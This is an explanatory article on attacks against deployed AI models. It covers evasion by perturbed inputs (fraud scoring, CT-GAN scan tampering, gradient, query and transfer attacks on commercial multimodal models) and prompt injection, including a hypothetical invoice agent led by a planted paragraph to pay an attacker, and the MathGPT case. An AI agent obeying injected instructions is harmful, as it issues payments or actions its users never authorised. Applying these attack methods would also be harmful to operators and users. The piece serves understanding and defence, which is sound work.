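# Perturbed inputs and injected instructions: attacks on deployed AI models and the limits of input validation

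## What does it mean to attack a deployed model through its input?

A deployed model is a trained AI model in use. Training has set its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, and they stay fixed while the model processes inputs such as emails, card transactions, chat questions and photographs of road signs. Many of these inputs come from strangers, some of whom stand to profit from a wrong output. An attacker with no access to the weights or training data may still be able to choose the input.

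One way to exploit that choice is to change a valid input, usually only slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The change is a perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial example. Security researchers call using such an input against a deployed model "evasion". The other way is prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in the input so that the model does something its operator or user did not ask for. Both differ from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the model's training data.

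### What the model does with an input

A hypothetical company receives a few thousand supplier invoices a month and uses two models to process them before paying.

One of them is a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and it scores invoices for fraud. Software reduces each invoice to four numbers, called its features: the amount, the ratio of that amount to the supplier's usual bill, the days since the supplier last changed its bank details, and the number of invoices the supplier has sent in the past month. From these the model computes a score between 0 and 1. Invoices that score at or above the company's chosen threshold of 0.8 go to a member of staff for review, and the rest go on to payment. If x stands for the features, f for the model and τ for the threshold, the rule is to hold the invoice when f(x) ≥ τ.

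This model receives only the four numbers, so nothing else on the invoice can influence the score. Training also built a single task into its weights, so no row of numbers can make it do anything other than score invoices for fraud.

The company's other model is a language model. Software splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model uses the sequence so far to compute which token is likely to come next. The software appends a token and runs the model again, repeating this until the output is complete. The input is a single sequence, even when its parts come from different people. Here it contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), then a request from a clerk in the accounts department, then the text of the invoice.

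The output may be an answer for the clerk to read, or it may be a tool call, which is structured text that the surrounding software recognises and executes, such as an order to the payment system with an account number, an amount and a date. A language model connected to tools in this way is an agent. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the loop in which an agent runs. Software prompts the model, processes the output, perhaps by calling a function with the values the model has filled in, and includes the result in the next prompt. The invoice agent may repeat this loop several times for a single bill, looking up the purchase order and comparing the amounts before it schedules a payment.

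Unlike the fraud model, a language model has no single task. The same weights will summarise an invoice, translate it or arrange to pay it, depending on the text that comes with it. The input text therefore contains both instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for the two. They compare the flaw with the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text from an input field becomes part of a database command.

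### Corrupting the data or changing the task

Suppose a fraudster poses as an established supplier, reports new bank details and sends an invoice for £9,800 six days later. The model scores the invoice at 0.86, and the company holds it. If the fraudster had asked for £9,100 and waited another week, the same fraud might have scored 0.77, and the company would have paid. The model would have worked as designed, but on data the fraudster had chosen to make it give the wrong result.

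In symbols, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) < τ while the correct decision is still to hold the invoice. If the change made the invoice genuine, a low score would be correct and there would be no attack. In the definition of a perturbation, a "valid" input is one of the kind the system exists to accept, whether or not the sender is honest.

How small the change has to be depends on the kind of input. Vassilev and colleagues explain that a perturbation to an image can be too slight for a person to see, so the person still recognises the original object while the classifier assigns the class the attacker wanted. A change to a row of invoice features doesn't need to be invisible, but it has to leave a believable invoice that the attacker still gains from sending. The NIST taxonomy includes published evasion attacks against financial applications, so attacks of this sort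 on numeric data exist at least in research.

*Input threats*, a chapter of the AI security guide from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), lists failed fraud detection as a possible consequence of evasion. It also separates untargeted attacks, where the attacker wants any wrong output, from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular wrong output. The distinction disappears for a yes-or-no model like the company's, because there is only one wrong answer for a fraudulent invoice.

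In an injection against the same company, the attacker would instead send an invoice with an ordinary amount from an ordinary supplier, with a paragraph added to the file for whatever software reads it. The paragraph contains instructions to skip the comparison with the purchase order and immediately schedule a transfer to an account the attacker names. A clerk then asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. If the model follows these instructions, the agent issues a payment order that neither the clerk nor the company asked for.

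In a direct injection, the attacker writes instructions to the model directly. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants them in content that the model later reads for someone else. The difference affects who is harmed, and Vassilev and colleagues point out that in many indirect attacks the victim is the model's own user.

The fraud model offers no protection against the injected paragraph, which targets the agent, because all four features of that invoice are ordinary and its text never enters the score. The £9,100 invoice targets the fraud model instead, and it has nothing unusual for the agent to flag because it contains only the instructions an invoice normally contains.

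Data and instructions are harder to tell apart in practice than these two cases suggest. If the attacker prints a false account number in the usual box and the agent pays it, the agent has done its own job on false data. This is ordinary fraud, and it is more like a perturbation than an injection. Imperative wording doesn't identify an injection, because honest invoices also contain imperatives, such as "pay within thirty days" or "quote this reference". The planted paragraph is an injection because its writer has no authority to set the agent's task, and a reader can't tell that from the words alone.

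In one real case, a change of task led to an action because an application executed the text that a language model produced. *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), an assessment commissioned by the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes the case. MathGPT, a public web application, answered arithmetic questions by passing each one to the language model GPT-3, which wrote a short program that the application then ran. In January 2023 Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp used direct injection to override the intended prompt, so that the model wrote other kinds of programs. These gave him access to the host system's environment variables and the application's key for GPT-3, and he could have crashed the service or used up its query budget.

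Evasion cases can be less clear-cut. The same assessment describes a man who filed at least 180 fraudulent unemployment claims in California, using stolen personal details and forged driving licences with photographs of himself in wigs. ID.me, an automated identity-verification service, compared each licence with a selfie in which he wore the same wig, and he collected at least $3.4 million. Vassilev and colleagues count a wig fraud against ID.me among real-world evasion attacks, but it fits the category only loosely because, on this account, the selfie did match the photograph on the licence and the deception lay in the licence itself.

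### How official taxonomies describe the two attacks

The UK assessors reviewed academic papers and government and industry reports up to February 2024, and sorted the vulnerabilities they found by life-cycle phase: design, development, deployment and maintenance. They labelled a vulnerability "AI" if it arises only because a system contains AI and "Software" if it would exist regardless. They used both labels if either AI or software could cause it.

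The assessors list "Susceptibility to Input Perturbation (AI)" under development and define it as altering valid inputs so that the outputs are incorrect. They see it as a risk mainly to systems that make decisions, such as autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis. They also list "Inadequate Input validation and sanitisation (AI)", which covers injected instructions or commands that lead a model to perform unintended tasks. (To sanitise an input is to remove or neutralise its dangerous parts.) An entry of the same name, labelled "Software", appears under design and concerns SQL injection, so the assessors reused the name of an old software flaw for a new one. Both AI entries belong to the development phase even though the attacker acts only when the model is in use, presumably because the weakness arises when the system is built.

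"Susceptibility to input perturbation" describes a property of the model, while "inadequate input validation" describes a missing defence. The NIST taxonomy gives good reason to doubt that adequate validation would eliminate injection, as the second name could easily suggest. If the cause is that data and instructions share a channel, checking the input does not remove it. Vassilev and colleagues write that current mitigations do not protect fully against all indirect injection techniques, and that designers may therefore plan on the assumption that such attacks are possible wherever a model processes untrusted material. Their diagnosis seems the better guide to the problem, and the British label is best read as a category name.

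The British assessment does not rank the vulnerabilities or consider how they relate to one another. It also reports that suitable real-world cases were scarce. Of the seven organisations and academics interviewed, only one had deployed its own AI system. The assessment therefore gave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology an orderly list of possible failures but little information about how often they occur.

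Vassilev and colleagues first classify attacks by the type of system. They place evasion under predictive AI, which covers models that output a category or a number, and prompt injection under generative AI, which covers models that produce text, images or other content. Within each type, they also sort attacks by the property of the system that the attacker violates. Evasion violates integrity because the system gives a wrong output that suits the attacker. Indirect prompt injection can violate integrity too, but it can also compromise privacy or make a system unavailable to its users. At the invoice company, a fraudster with a perturbed invoice can get at most a wrong score from the scoring model, while an attacker who targets the agent might obtain a payment, copy the supplier file or stop invoices from going through for a morning.

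The convenient division between predictive and generative systems does not quite match the division between the attacks. Generative models can do predictive work, as NIST notes, and several attacks on language models use the same kind of mathematical search that produces adversarial images. OWASP gives the example of someone who alters a few words in an offensive message to get it past a forum filter that uses a large language model. This is evasion because the model's task is still to filter messages, but it gets this one wrong. If the invoice company replaced its fraud-scoring model with a language model that read the whole document, the new scorer would be open to both attacks. OWASP's criterion, whether the attacker supplies misleading data or manipulative instructions, works better here.

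### Checking the input first

Input validation is any check that can reject, alter or flag an input before a person or program acts on the model's output. The component that performs the check is the validator. Many checks need a baseline, which is reference data that the operator treats as ground truth about what a normal or legitimate input looks like. OWASP uses "input validation" more narrowly, to mean detecting input that is invalid or differs significantly from the training data. One method it describes compares each input with a "ground truth data set" and flags the input if it is sufficiently dissimilar.

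Such a comparison is limited by the data behind it. Suppose the invoice company uses last year's paid invoices as its baseline. If it bought only from domestic suppliers that year, the first honest bill from abroad will look suspicious. Any fraudulent invoices it paid without noticing are also part of the baseline, so the next fraud of the same kind will look normal.

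## What access does an attacker need?

Defenders of computer systems have long thought of an attack as unauthorised access, in which an intruder enters a network, gains higher privileges and copies out data. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe this as the traditional pattern and argue that AI has given attackers a further aim, manipulating what a system outputs. An attacker with that aim may not need unauthorised access. For example, the fraudster who bills the invoice company for £9,100 sends the bill to the same email address that every other supplier uses.

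### Three routes to the model

An attacker can get hostile input to a model in three ways. They can break into the data path, meaning the devices, networks and programs that carry an input to the model. They can use an open channel, as any customer could. Or they can plant content or objects where the system will later pick them up as input. Only the first requires unauthorised access to the system, but all three can lead to unauthorised actions, such as a payment.

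An attacker may break in by intercepting readings between a sensor and the model, logging in with a stolen password, or sending requests to an API endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests from other programs) that doesn't check who is calling. Insiders can also break in by exceeding their permissions. For example, a hospital technician who is allowed to open a scan may not be allowed to alter it.

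An attacker who breaks into the company's systems can make changes that an outsider can't. One of the fraud model's four features, the number of days since the supplier last changed its bank details, comes from the company's own records. An outsider can only wait for that number to grow, whereas someone who can edit the records can change it from 6 to 600. Conventional security is still the main protection against this. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners on AI in industrial systems, advises operators that access control, auditing and encryption still apply and that prompt injection is an additional risk.

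*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry, conducted between April and July 2023. Of these, 32.8% said that outsiders could submit inputs to their model and see the outputs, and another 7.4% said that outsiders could submit inputs but not see the outputs. A quarter (25.1%) gave outsiders no access to the model, its data or its outputs, and another quarter left at least one of the questions blank. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, social media and online groups, so the shares are only a rough guide, and they describe a time before agents were common.

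An attacker who cannot query a company's model may still be able to plant instructions in the content it reads. The company's agent might answer only to employees, for example, yet read email from anyone. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that researchers manipulated the AI assistant in Slack, a workplace messaging service, with instructions posted in a public channel. In the physical world, an attacker with a line of sight and basic equipment can project a pattern onto an object in a camera's view. On the web, site owners, contributors and adversaries can all embed instructions in a page, as Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. A site owner needs nobody's permission to do this. An adversary might have to hack the site first, but would not have to break into the system that later reads it.

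### Tampering with CT scans in a hospital

The best-documented break-in of this kind was done as research. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tested whether someone could alter a patient's CT scan between the scanner and the radiologist. They ran two separate experiments, one on access and one on the effect of the altered images.

For the first, a hospital gave the researchers permission to attack its radiology department. They waited one night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, found the scanner room and connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, between the scanner's workstation and the network. Installing it and hiding it under a floor panel took 30 seconds. They could then control it over Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. To check that they could intercept and manipulate scans, they scanned a medical dummy. The workstation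 sent the images across the network twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that nominally used TLS encryption but was also readable. Within ten minutes they had also collected more than 27 staff members' usernames and passwords.

The second experiment used scans from a public dataset. The researchers' software cut a small cube out of a scan, blanked its centre and had a neural network fill the gap to match the surrounding anatomy. A network trained on large nodules added what looked like a tumour, and another trained on tiny harmless nodules erased existing tumours. Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 100 scans, 70 of them altered.

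The radiologists did not know about the tampering when they read the first 80 scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the cases where the researchers had added it. Where the researchers had removed it, Mirsky and colleagues report that the radiologists judged 94% of patients healthy, but the patient-by-patient table in the same paper gives 81 of 90 readings, or 90%. The radiologists were right in 59 of 60 readings of the 20 untouched scans in this batch, so poor skill doesn't explain the errors.

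Then the researchers told the radiologists about the attack and gave them the last 20 scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients whose scans had cancer added and 87% of those whose scans had cancer removed. Each figure comes from only 15 readings (five scans, three readers), but the warning clearly didn't solve the problem. The radiologists also mistook some genuine scans for fakes.

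The researchers also ran the first 80 scans through a cancer-screening model that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017. They write that the attack fooled it every time, but their table again differs a little. The model found cancer in all 30 patients who had only a fake tumour, and it still found cancer in 4 of the 30 whose tumours the researchers had removed from the scans.

The altered scans are perturbed inputs, but unlike perturbations that mislead only a model, they fooled both experts and software because the images showed what a tumour looks like. The quality of the forgery also mattered. When the researchers simply pasted in tumours copied from other scans, one radiologist spotted all ten fakes, but also rejected three of ten genuine scans.

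All this describes hospital networks in 2019, when a supplier of hospital imaging software with more than 2,000 installations told the researchers that its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice". DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, already allowed for digital signatures, and some suppliers offered them, but the researchers had never seen a hospital network use them. *Machine Learning based Medical Image Deepfake Detection* (2021) later compared methods for recognising doctored scans, but such a comparison doesn't show what hospitals have installed. Neither study should be taken to describe hospital networks today.

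### What the attacker knows about the model

Access determines whether an attacker can deliver an input, not whether they know which input to deliver. The intruder in the scanner room may know nothing about the screening software. Someone who has downloaded a publicly released model can examine it in full, but may have no access to any company that uses it.

An attacker with full knowledge of the model (white-box access) has its weights and can calculate how each part of an input affects the output. An attacker with only query access (black-box) submits inputs, observes the outputs and works towards a wrong one by trial and error. This search is harder when the outputs show only the model's final decision and not its confidence. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, only 4.1% of respondents described a system that gave outsiders what they would need for white-box evasion. When Grosse and colleagues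 dropped the requirement to have the model itself, the share of exposed systems rose to 34.6%.

An attacker can also work without querying the target. In a transfer attack, they build or obtain a similar model, craft an adversarial example against it, and send that input to the target, hoping it makes the same mistake. The invoice fraudster has little query access. Each attempt requires a plausible invoice, risks arrest, and reveals only whether the company pays, not the model's score. Practising on their own fraud model would be safer, if the fraudster could find suitable data to train it.

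### What rate limits and access control stop

A rate limit caps how often each user may query a model. Whether it hinders an attack depends on how many queries the attack needs. OWASP gives rough typical figures for this. The times below assume a limit of one query a minute, as in OWASP's worked example.

| Attack | Queries to the target | Time at one a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion with no knowledge of the model | Thousands | About seven days for 10,000 |
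| Evasion with full knowledge | Roughly a tenth as many | Hours |
| Adversarial patch (a small altered area of the input) | Tens | Under two hours |
| Transfer from a similar model | None | The limit has no effect |
| Prompt injection | Dozens to hundreds, or one ready-made input | From a minute to several hours |

A rate limit helps against an attacker who has to search for a weakness through the operator's interface, because a week of near-identical queries gives the operator time to notice. A rate limit doesn't stop a single prepared input, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can do most of the searching on their own hardware. In an indirect injection, the attacker may never query the victim's system, because the victim's software fetches the planted text. Attackers can also spread their queries over many accounts. Some operators can't set a strict limit. OWASP mentions emergency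 dispatch and real-time fraud detection, where a delayed answer may do harm.

Published attacks may overstate what query access achieves. Grosse and colleagues compared the query limits their respondents reported with the number of queries used in 11 papers on black-box evasion. The attacks in eight of the papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a limit in that range. Most systems that accepted queries allowed either fewer than 100 or an unlimited number. Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, note that recent studies claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers. The attacks worked less well when Wu and colleagues ran them against commercial cloud services instead of models on their own machines, and they blame common mistakes in the earlier experiments.

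Access control limits who may query the model. This reduces the number of potential attackers and ties each query to an account, which helps an operator enforce a rate limit or investigate an incident. Insiders and anyone who has stolen an authorized user's password can still query the model.

### Authentic inputs can still be hostile

Authentication, encryption and digital signatures help establish where an input came from. Authentication checks that a sender is who they claim to be. Encryption stops others from reading data in transit, and protocols such as TLS, when they work properly, also detect changes made along the way. A digital signature stays with the data after it arrives. The sender's software computes a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with a secret key, and the recipient checks the result with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the file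 since it was signed.

Together these establish an input's provenance, verifiable information about where it came from and whether it changed on the way. Mirsky and colleagues consider signatures from the scanner the best way to detect their hospital attack, provided that the radiologist's software verifies them. A device hidden between the scanner and the network could still alter the image, but it couldn't produce a valid signature for the altered version.

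A valid signature shows only that the holder of a certain key signed exactly this data. The holder may be dishonest, or may have signed something harmful without knowing it. If someone projects a pattern onto a road sign, a camera that signs its pictures will sign an accurate picture of the altered sign. A fraudster can sign a fraudulent invoice with a valid key. An honest supplier whose invoice template contains a planted paragraph will sign that paragraph along with the rest.

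An agent can pass an attack on to the systems it works with. If the invoice agent follows the planted paragraph, it sends the payment system an order from its own account, with valid credentials. As OWASP puts it, "Authentication confirms identity, not intent". The payment system can correctly verify that the order came from the company's agent even though an attacker caused the agent to send it.

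Provenance rules out tampering between the signer and the recipient and gives the operator someone to hold responsible. The operator can also use it to trust some sources less than others, but still has to judge what the input contains.

### What real attackers do

Much of the research on evasion assumes an attacker who computes gradients, which show how a small change in each part of an input would shift the output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues checked whether this happens outside the laboratory by searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

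They then examined data from a security company's phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion tricks that had been known for decades and still worked.

In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector that they could query but not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-place team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But the third-place team was the first to submit a solution and the winning team the last, so the number of queries is a poor measure of how much human time an attack takes. Attackers can also get little feedback, as with Facebook's spam filter. It has several layers, each of which combines machine learning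 with other techniques, and the early ones block bulk attempts such as repeated queries. An attacker has to get past every layer and doesn't receive an immediate answer.

Their explanation is economic: attackers use the cheapest method that works. This is persuasive, but the lack of reported incidents is weaker evidence than it seems, because a successful evasion may leave nothing to report and a finished phishing page doesn't show how its maker arrived at it. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)".

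Smith and Ingram go further, citing Apruzzese and colleagues for the view that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access". That is a large assumption, because getting access is the hard part of a break-in. The phishing pages and the contest show that simple tricks can work better than calculation, but the attackers in both cases used an open channel, so neither example shows that breaking in is easier than sending a crafted input. The hospital test supports Smith and Ingram's view better, at least for a building where an intruder can follow the cleaners in.

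More recent work has added more arguments, on both sides, than data. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) doubts that gradient attacks are a realistic threat to systems that detect network intrusions. Outsiders can't obtain these models' gradients or query them, and the features constrain one another, so an attacker can't change them freely. The paper relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for its claim that real gradient attacks are absent. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers a counterargument, which is that an attacker without gradients could try changes at random, keep whichever works best and repeat. This is an assumption about attackers rather than an observation, but it identifies a real gap in the sceptical argument, because a model isn't necessarily safe from evasion even if real attackers don't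 compute gradients.

There is now evidence of planted instructions outside the laboratory. Google searched an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month for known injection phrases, used a language model to judge the intent of each passage, and then reviewed the results by hand. Most of what it found was pranks, attempts to make AI assistants recommend a business, or notices meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts to steal data or delete files were crude. But malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The search left out most social media and any injection in unfamiliar wording. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own examples from live websites in the same week.

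These findings fit the economic explanation, since typing a sentence into a web page costs almost nothing. Google uses the same reasoning to predict more attacks. Until recently, a compromised AI system often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably, so attackers had little to gain from planting an injection. More capable agents make a successful injection more valuable, and attackers who automate their work with agents pay less for each attempt.

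## How does a small change to a valid input produce a wrong decision?

Criminals may seldom calculate their perturbations, but the calculation shows why a small change can fool a model at all, however the attacker finds it. As before, the attacker adds a change δ to a valid input x, but the change must now stay within a budget, ε. Researchers often apply the budget to each number in the input separately, so that no pixel or feature may move by more than ε:

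find δ such that f(x + δ) leads to the wrong decision, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i

The attacker needs the altered input to still pass for the same thing, and the budget is a proxy for that. The proxy works well for photographs but less well for invoices and road signs.

### Many small changes add up

Suppose a fraud model has 1,000 features. It multiplies each one by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and holds the input for review if the score is positive. Every weight is either +0.05 or −0.05, and ε is 0.01.

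The attacker subtracts 0.01 from each feature with a positive weight and adds 0.01 to each feature with a negative weight. Each weight has a magnitude of 0.05, so each change lowers the score by 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, and all 1,000 changes together lower it by 0.5. A score of +0.4 becomes −0.1, and the model accepts the input.

Now suppose changes of the same size go up or down at random, as sensor noise might. About half raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel out. Their total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.0005 × √1,000, or about 0.016. To flip the decision, the total would have to be 25 standard deviations from its average. A model can therefore work well on noisy inputs for years and still fail on a perturbation whose individual changes are no larger than the noise.

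The gap widens with the number of features, because aligned changes grow in proportion to that number and random ones only in proportion to its square root. With the same weights and budget:

| Features | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.016 |
| 150,528 (a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels) | 75 | 0.19 |

Real image models tend to have smaller weights than this, so the last row exaggerates the shift, but not the ratio between the two columns. With only four features, as in the first row, small changes can't add up to a large shift, so the invoice fraudster had to make changes that anyone could see, cutting £700 from the bill and waiting another week.

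Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker who changes each input value by ε can move a linear model's score by εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average size. They tried the attack on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when they changed each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The changes are visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

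### Following the gradient

A neural network has a gradient at each input, but no single list of weights linking its input to its output. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common networks behave almost linearly over short distances, because their designers chose components that make them easy to train. If so, an attacker can use the gradient in place of the weights from the linear example.

Their fast gradient sign method takes one step. The attacker runs the model on x and computes the loss J, a number that grows as the output moves away from the correct label y. During training, software works backwards from the loss to find how to adjust each weight. The attacker continues the same calculation back to the input, keeps only the plus or minus sign for each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

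x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The sign of the gradient is enough because the budget applies to each pixel separately. Changing a pixel by its full allowance takes nothing from the others, so the attacker does this even for pixels with little influence. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the attacker must then clip any value outside the valid range, which is 0 to 255 for an ordinary digital image.

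With the same budget of 0.25, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Photographs needed a far smaller budget. In one example, Goodfellow and colleagues made GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, misclassify a photograph with a budget equal to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They also trained networks on digits with random noise added to test whether this would help. These networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of the adversarial digits, depending on the type of noise.

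One large step can miss, because a network's gradient changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) gives the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + η · sign(∇ₓJ(xᵗ, y)))

where η is the step size and Π, the projection, returns any value that has gone over budget to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel starts at 100, the budget is 16 and the step size is 1. The pixel may end up anywhere from 84 to 116. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel reaches 116 after 16 steps, and the projection cancels the seventeenth. If the gradient later reverses, the pixel comes back down.

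An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer uses the loss for that answer instead and changes the pixels to reduce it. Other methods search for the smallest change that succeeds, without fixing a size limit in advance. Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion of linear spam filters to 2004, and gradient attacks on neural networks to two groups working independently in 2013.

### Searching with queries

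An attacker who can see only the model's score can still work out which way to change each feature. In the linear example, they could submit the original input, then resubmit it once for each of the 1,000 features with only that feature slightly raised, and note whether the score went up or down. After these 1,001 queries, they would know the sign of every weight. An image has too many pixels for this, so practical attacks change many pixels at once and estimate the gradient from the results.

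If the model returns only a decision, an attacker who makes a small change to the input usually sees no difference. The Boundary Attack, which Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first method for this setting, is a random walk along the border between two decisions. The attacker starts with an input that the model already gets wrong, even one that looks nothing like the original, and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that makes the model's answer correct again. The attack ends with an input close to the original and just on the wrong side of the border. A later method, HopSkipJump, needs fewer queries because it uses the model's answers near the border to estimate which way the border faces.

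### Transfer to models the attacker has never seen

Transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes all the gradients on their own model, succeed surprisingly often. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, as summarised by Vassilev and colleagues, found single perturbations that cause errors when added to most images and that also work against networks of other designs.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer by arguing that models trained for the same task learn similar weights, so a change aligned with one model's weights is roughly aligned with another's. They tested this by making adversarial digits for one network and showing them to two other models. When the original network and a simple linear classifier both got a digit wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. For a strongly non-linear model, the figure was 54.3%.

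The best current evidence comes from multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. A vision encoder turns each image into lists of numbers that the language model uses. Companies don't publish the encoders in their commercial models, but anyone can download others, such as the CLIP family.

In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues paired 1,000 source images with 1,000 unrelated target images. They adjusted each source image until five public models represented it much as they represented its target, both as a whole and patch by patch. Each colour value could move by at most 16 of its 255 levels in total over 300 steps. In August 2026 they sent the adjusted images to commercial models and asked for descriptions of no more than 25 words. Each model also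 described the target images. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then rated how similar the two descriptions in each pair were, and a rating of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success.

| Model attacked | Best earlier method tested | New method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Lenient judging doesn't seem to be the main reason these figures are so high. Under the same scoring, one of the oldest attacks in the comparison succeeded about once in 1,000 attempts against six slightly earlier commercial models, so GPT-4o rarely scores unrelated descriptions as matches. These results measure only wrong captions, though. A model that describes a photograph of one thing as another might or might not approve a false insurance claim because of it.

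Much of the success came from preventing the perturbation from fitting the public models too closely. At each step, Jia and colleagues varied the image's brightness and colour balance and averaged the gradients. In a smaller trial on 100 pairs, the average success rate across six commercial models was 85.5% with this variation and 67.5% without it.

Other groups have had similar success. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) attacked 15 models from seven companies and did better than earlier methods on every closed model. They filtered fine-grained detail out of the gradient, on the theory that this detail reflects peculiarities of the model used to calculate it. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success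 rates of 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. Yuan and colleagues used the same image collections and the same GPT-4o judge as Jia and colleagues, so the two studies share any bias in the scoring. Even so, companies should not expect secret weights to protect their models from gradient attacks.

### Records and programs that must stay valid

Almost any set of pixel values makes an image, but many rows of numbers describe nothing that could exist. An account's age can't be negative, and a supplier can't have sent 3.4 invoices. Features also depend on one another. If a supplier's usual bill is £7,000, an invoice for £9,800 is 1.4 times the usual amount. An attacker who lowers the amount to £9,100 also lowers the ratio to 1.3, whether or not the gradient points that way. Other features, such as credit history, come from records the attacker can't edit.

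Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, measured how much these restrictions matter, using four public datasets on card fraud and loan default. In one of them, from the lender Lending Club, the monthly instalment has to follow from the amount A, the monthly interest rate r and the number of months t:

instalment = A · r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If an attacker changes only the instalment, to $330, a simple arithmetic check shows that the record is false.

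Zeng and colleagues attacked a neural network with a version of projected gradient descent that could change each feature by up to 0.1 after rescaling (a tenth of a standard deviation for numerical fields). They first ignored the rules for valid records during the attack and discarded the invalid ones at the end. The attack changed thousands of the model's predictions, but on average only 3.7 of the altered records were valid. When they recalculated the instalment after every step, the average number of valid records with a changed prediction rose to 2,071. It rose to 2,832.3 when they also froze the fields that a borrower can't edit.

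The attack did better with fewer fields to change, probably because it could no longer break other rules by altering the frozen fields. One such rule is that a borrower can't have more open accounts than total accounts. The share of altered records that obeyed every rule rose from 78% to 100%.

On a dataset of online card payments, freezing fields had the opposite effect. Repairing the records during the attack raised the number of valid successes from 0 to 93.7, but freezing the fields outside the attacker's control cut it to 4.3. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the danger depends on whether the attacker can change the features the model relies on. This gives operators a reason to base decisions on their own records as well as on what applicants declare.

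Many fraud teams use XGBoost, which combines a large number of decision trees. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, so the model's output changes in jumps and there is no useful gradient to follow. Zeng and colleagues therefore attacked it with queries. They measured how well XGBoost ranked the rare frauds above honest payments, where 1 is a perfect score. On the online payments, the attack lowered this score to 0.037, but only 3.2% of the altered records were valid. With the invalid ones removed, the score was 0.548. The first figure overstates the model's weakness and the second may understate it, because neither comes from an attack limited to valid records from the start.

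These experiments set the budget in standard deviations, which don't measure how hard or expensive a change would be for a fraudster to make. The counts also include any changed prediction, so some of the 2,832 may be good loans that the model now rejects, which no borrower would want.

Some attacks on tabular models build the rules into the search. MOEVA, which *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* also tests, searches without gradients for records that fool the model, differ little from the original and break as few rules as possible. Cartella and colleagues designed attacks on fraud detection that account for fields the attacker can't edit, according to *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

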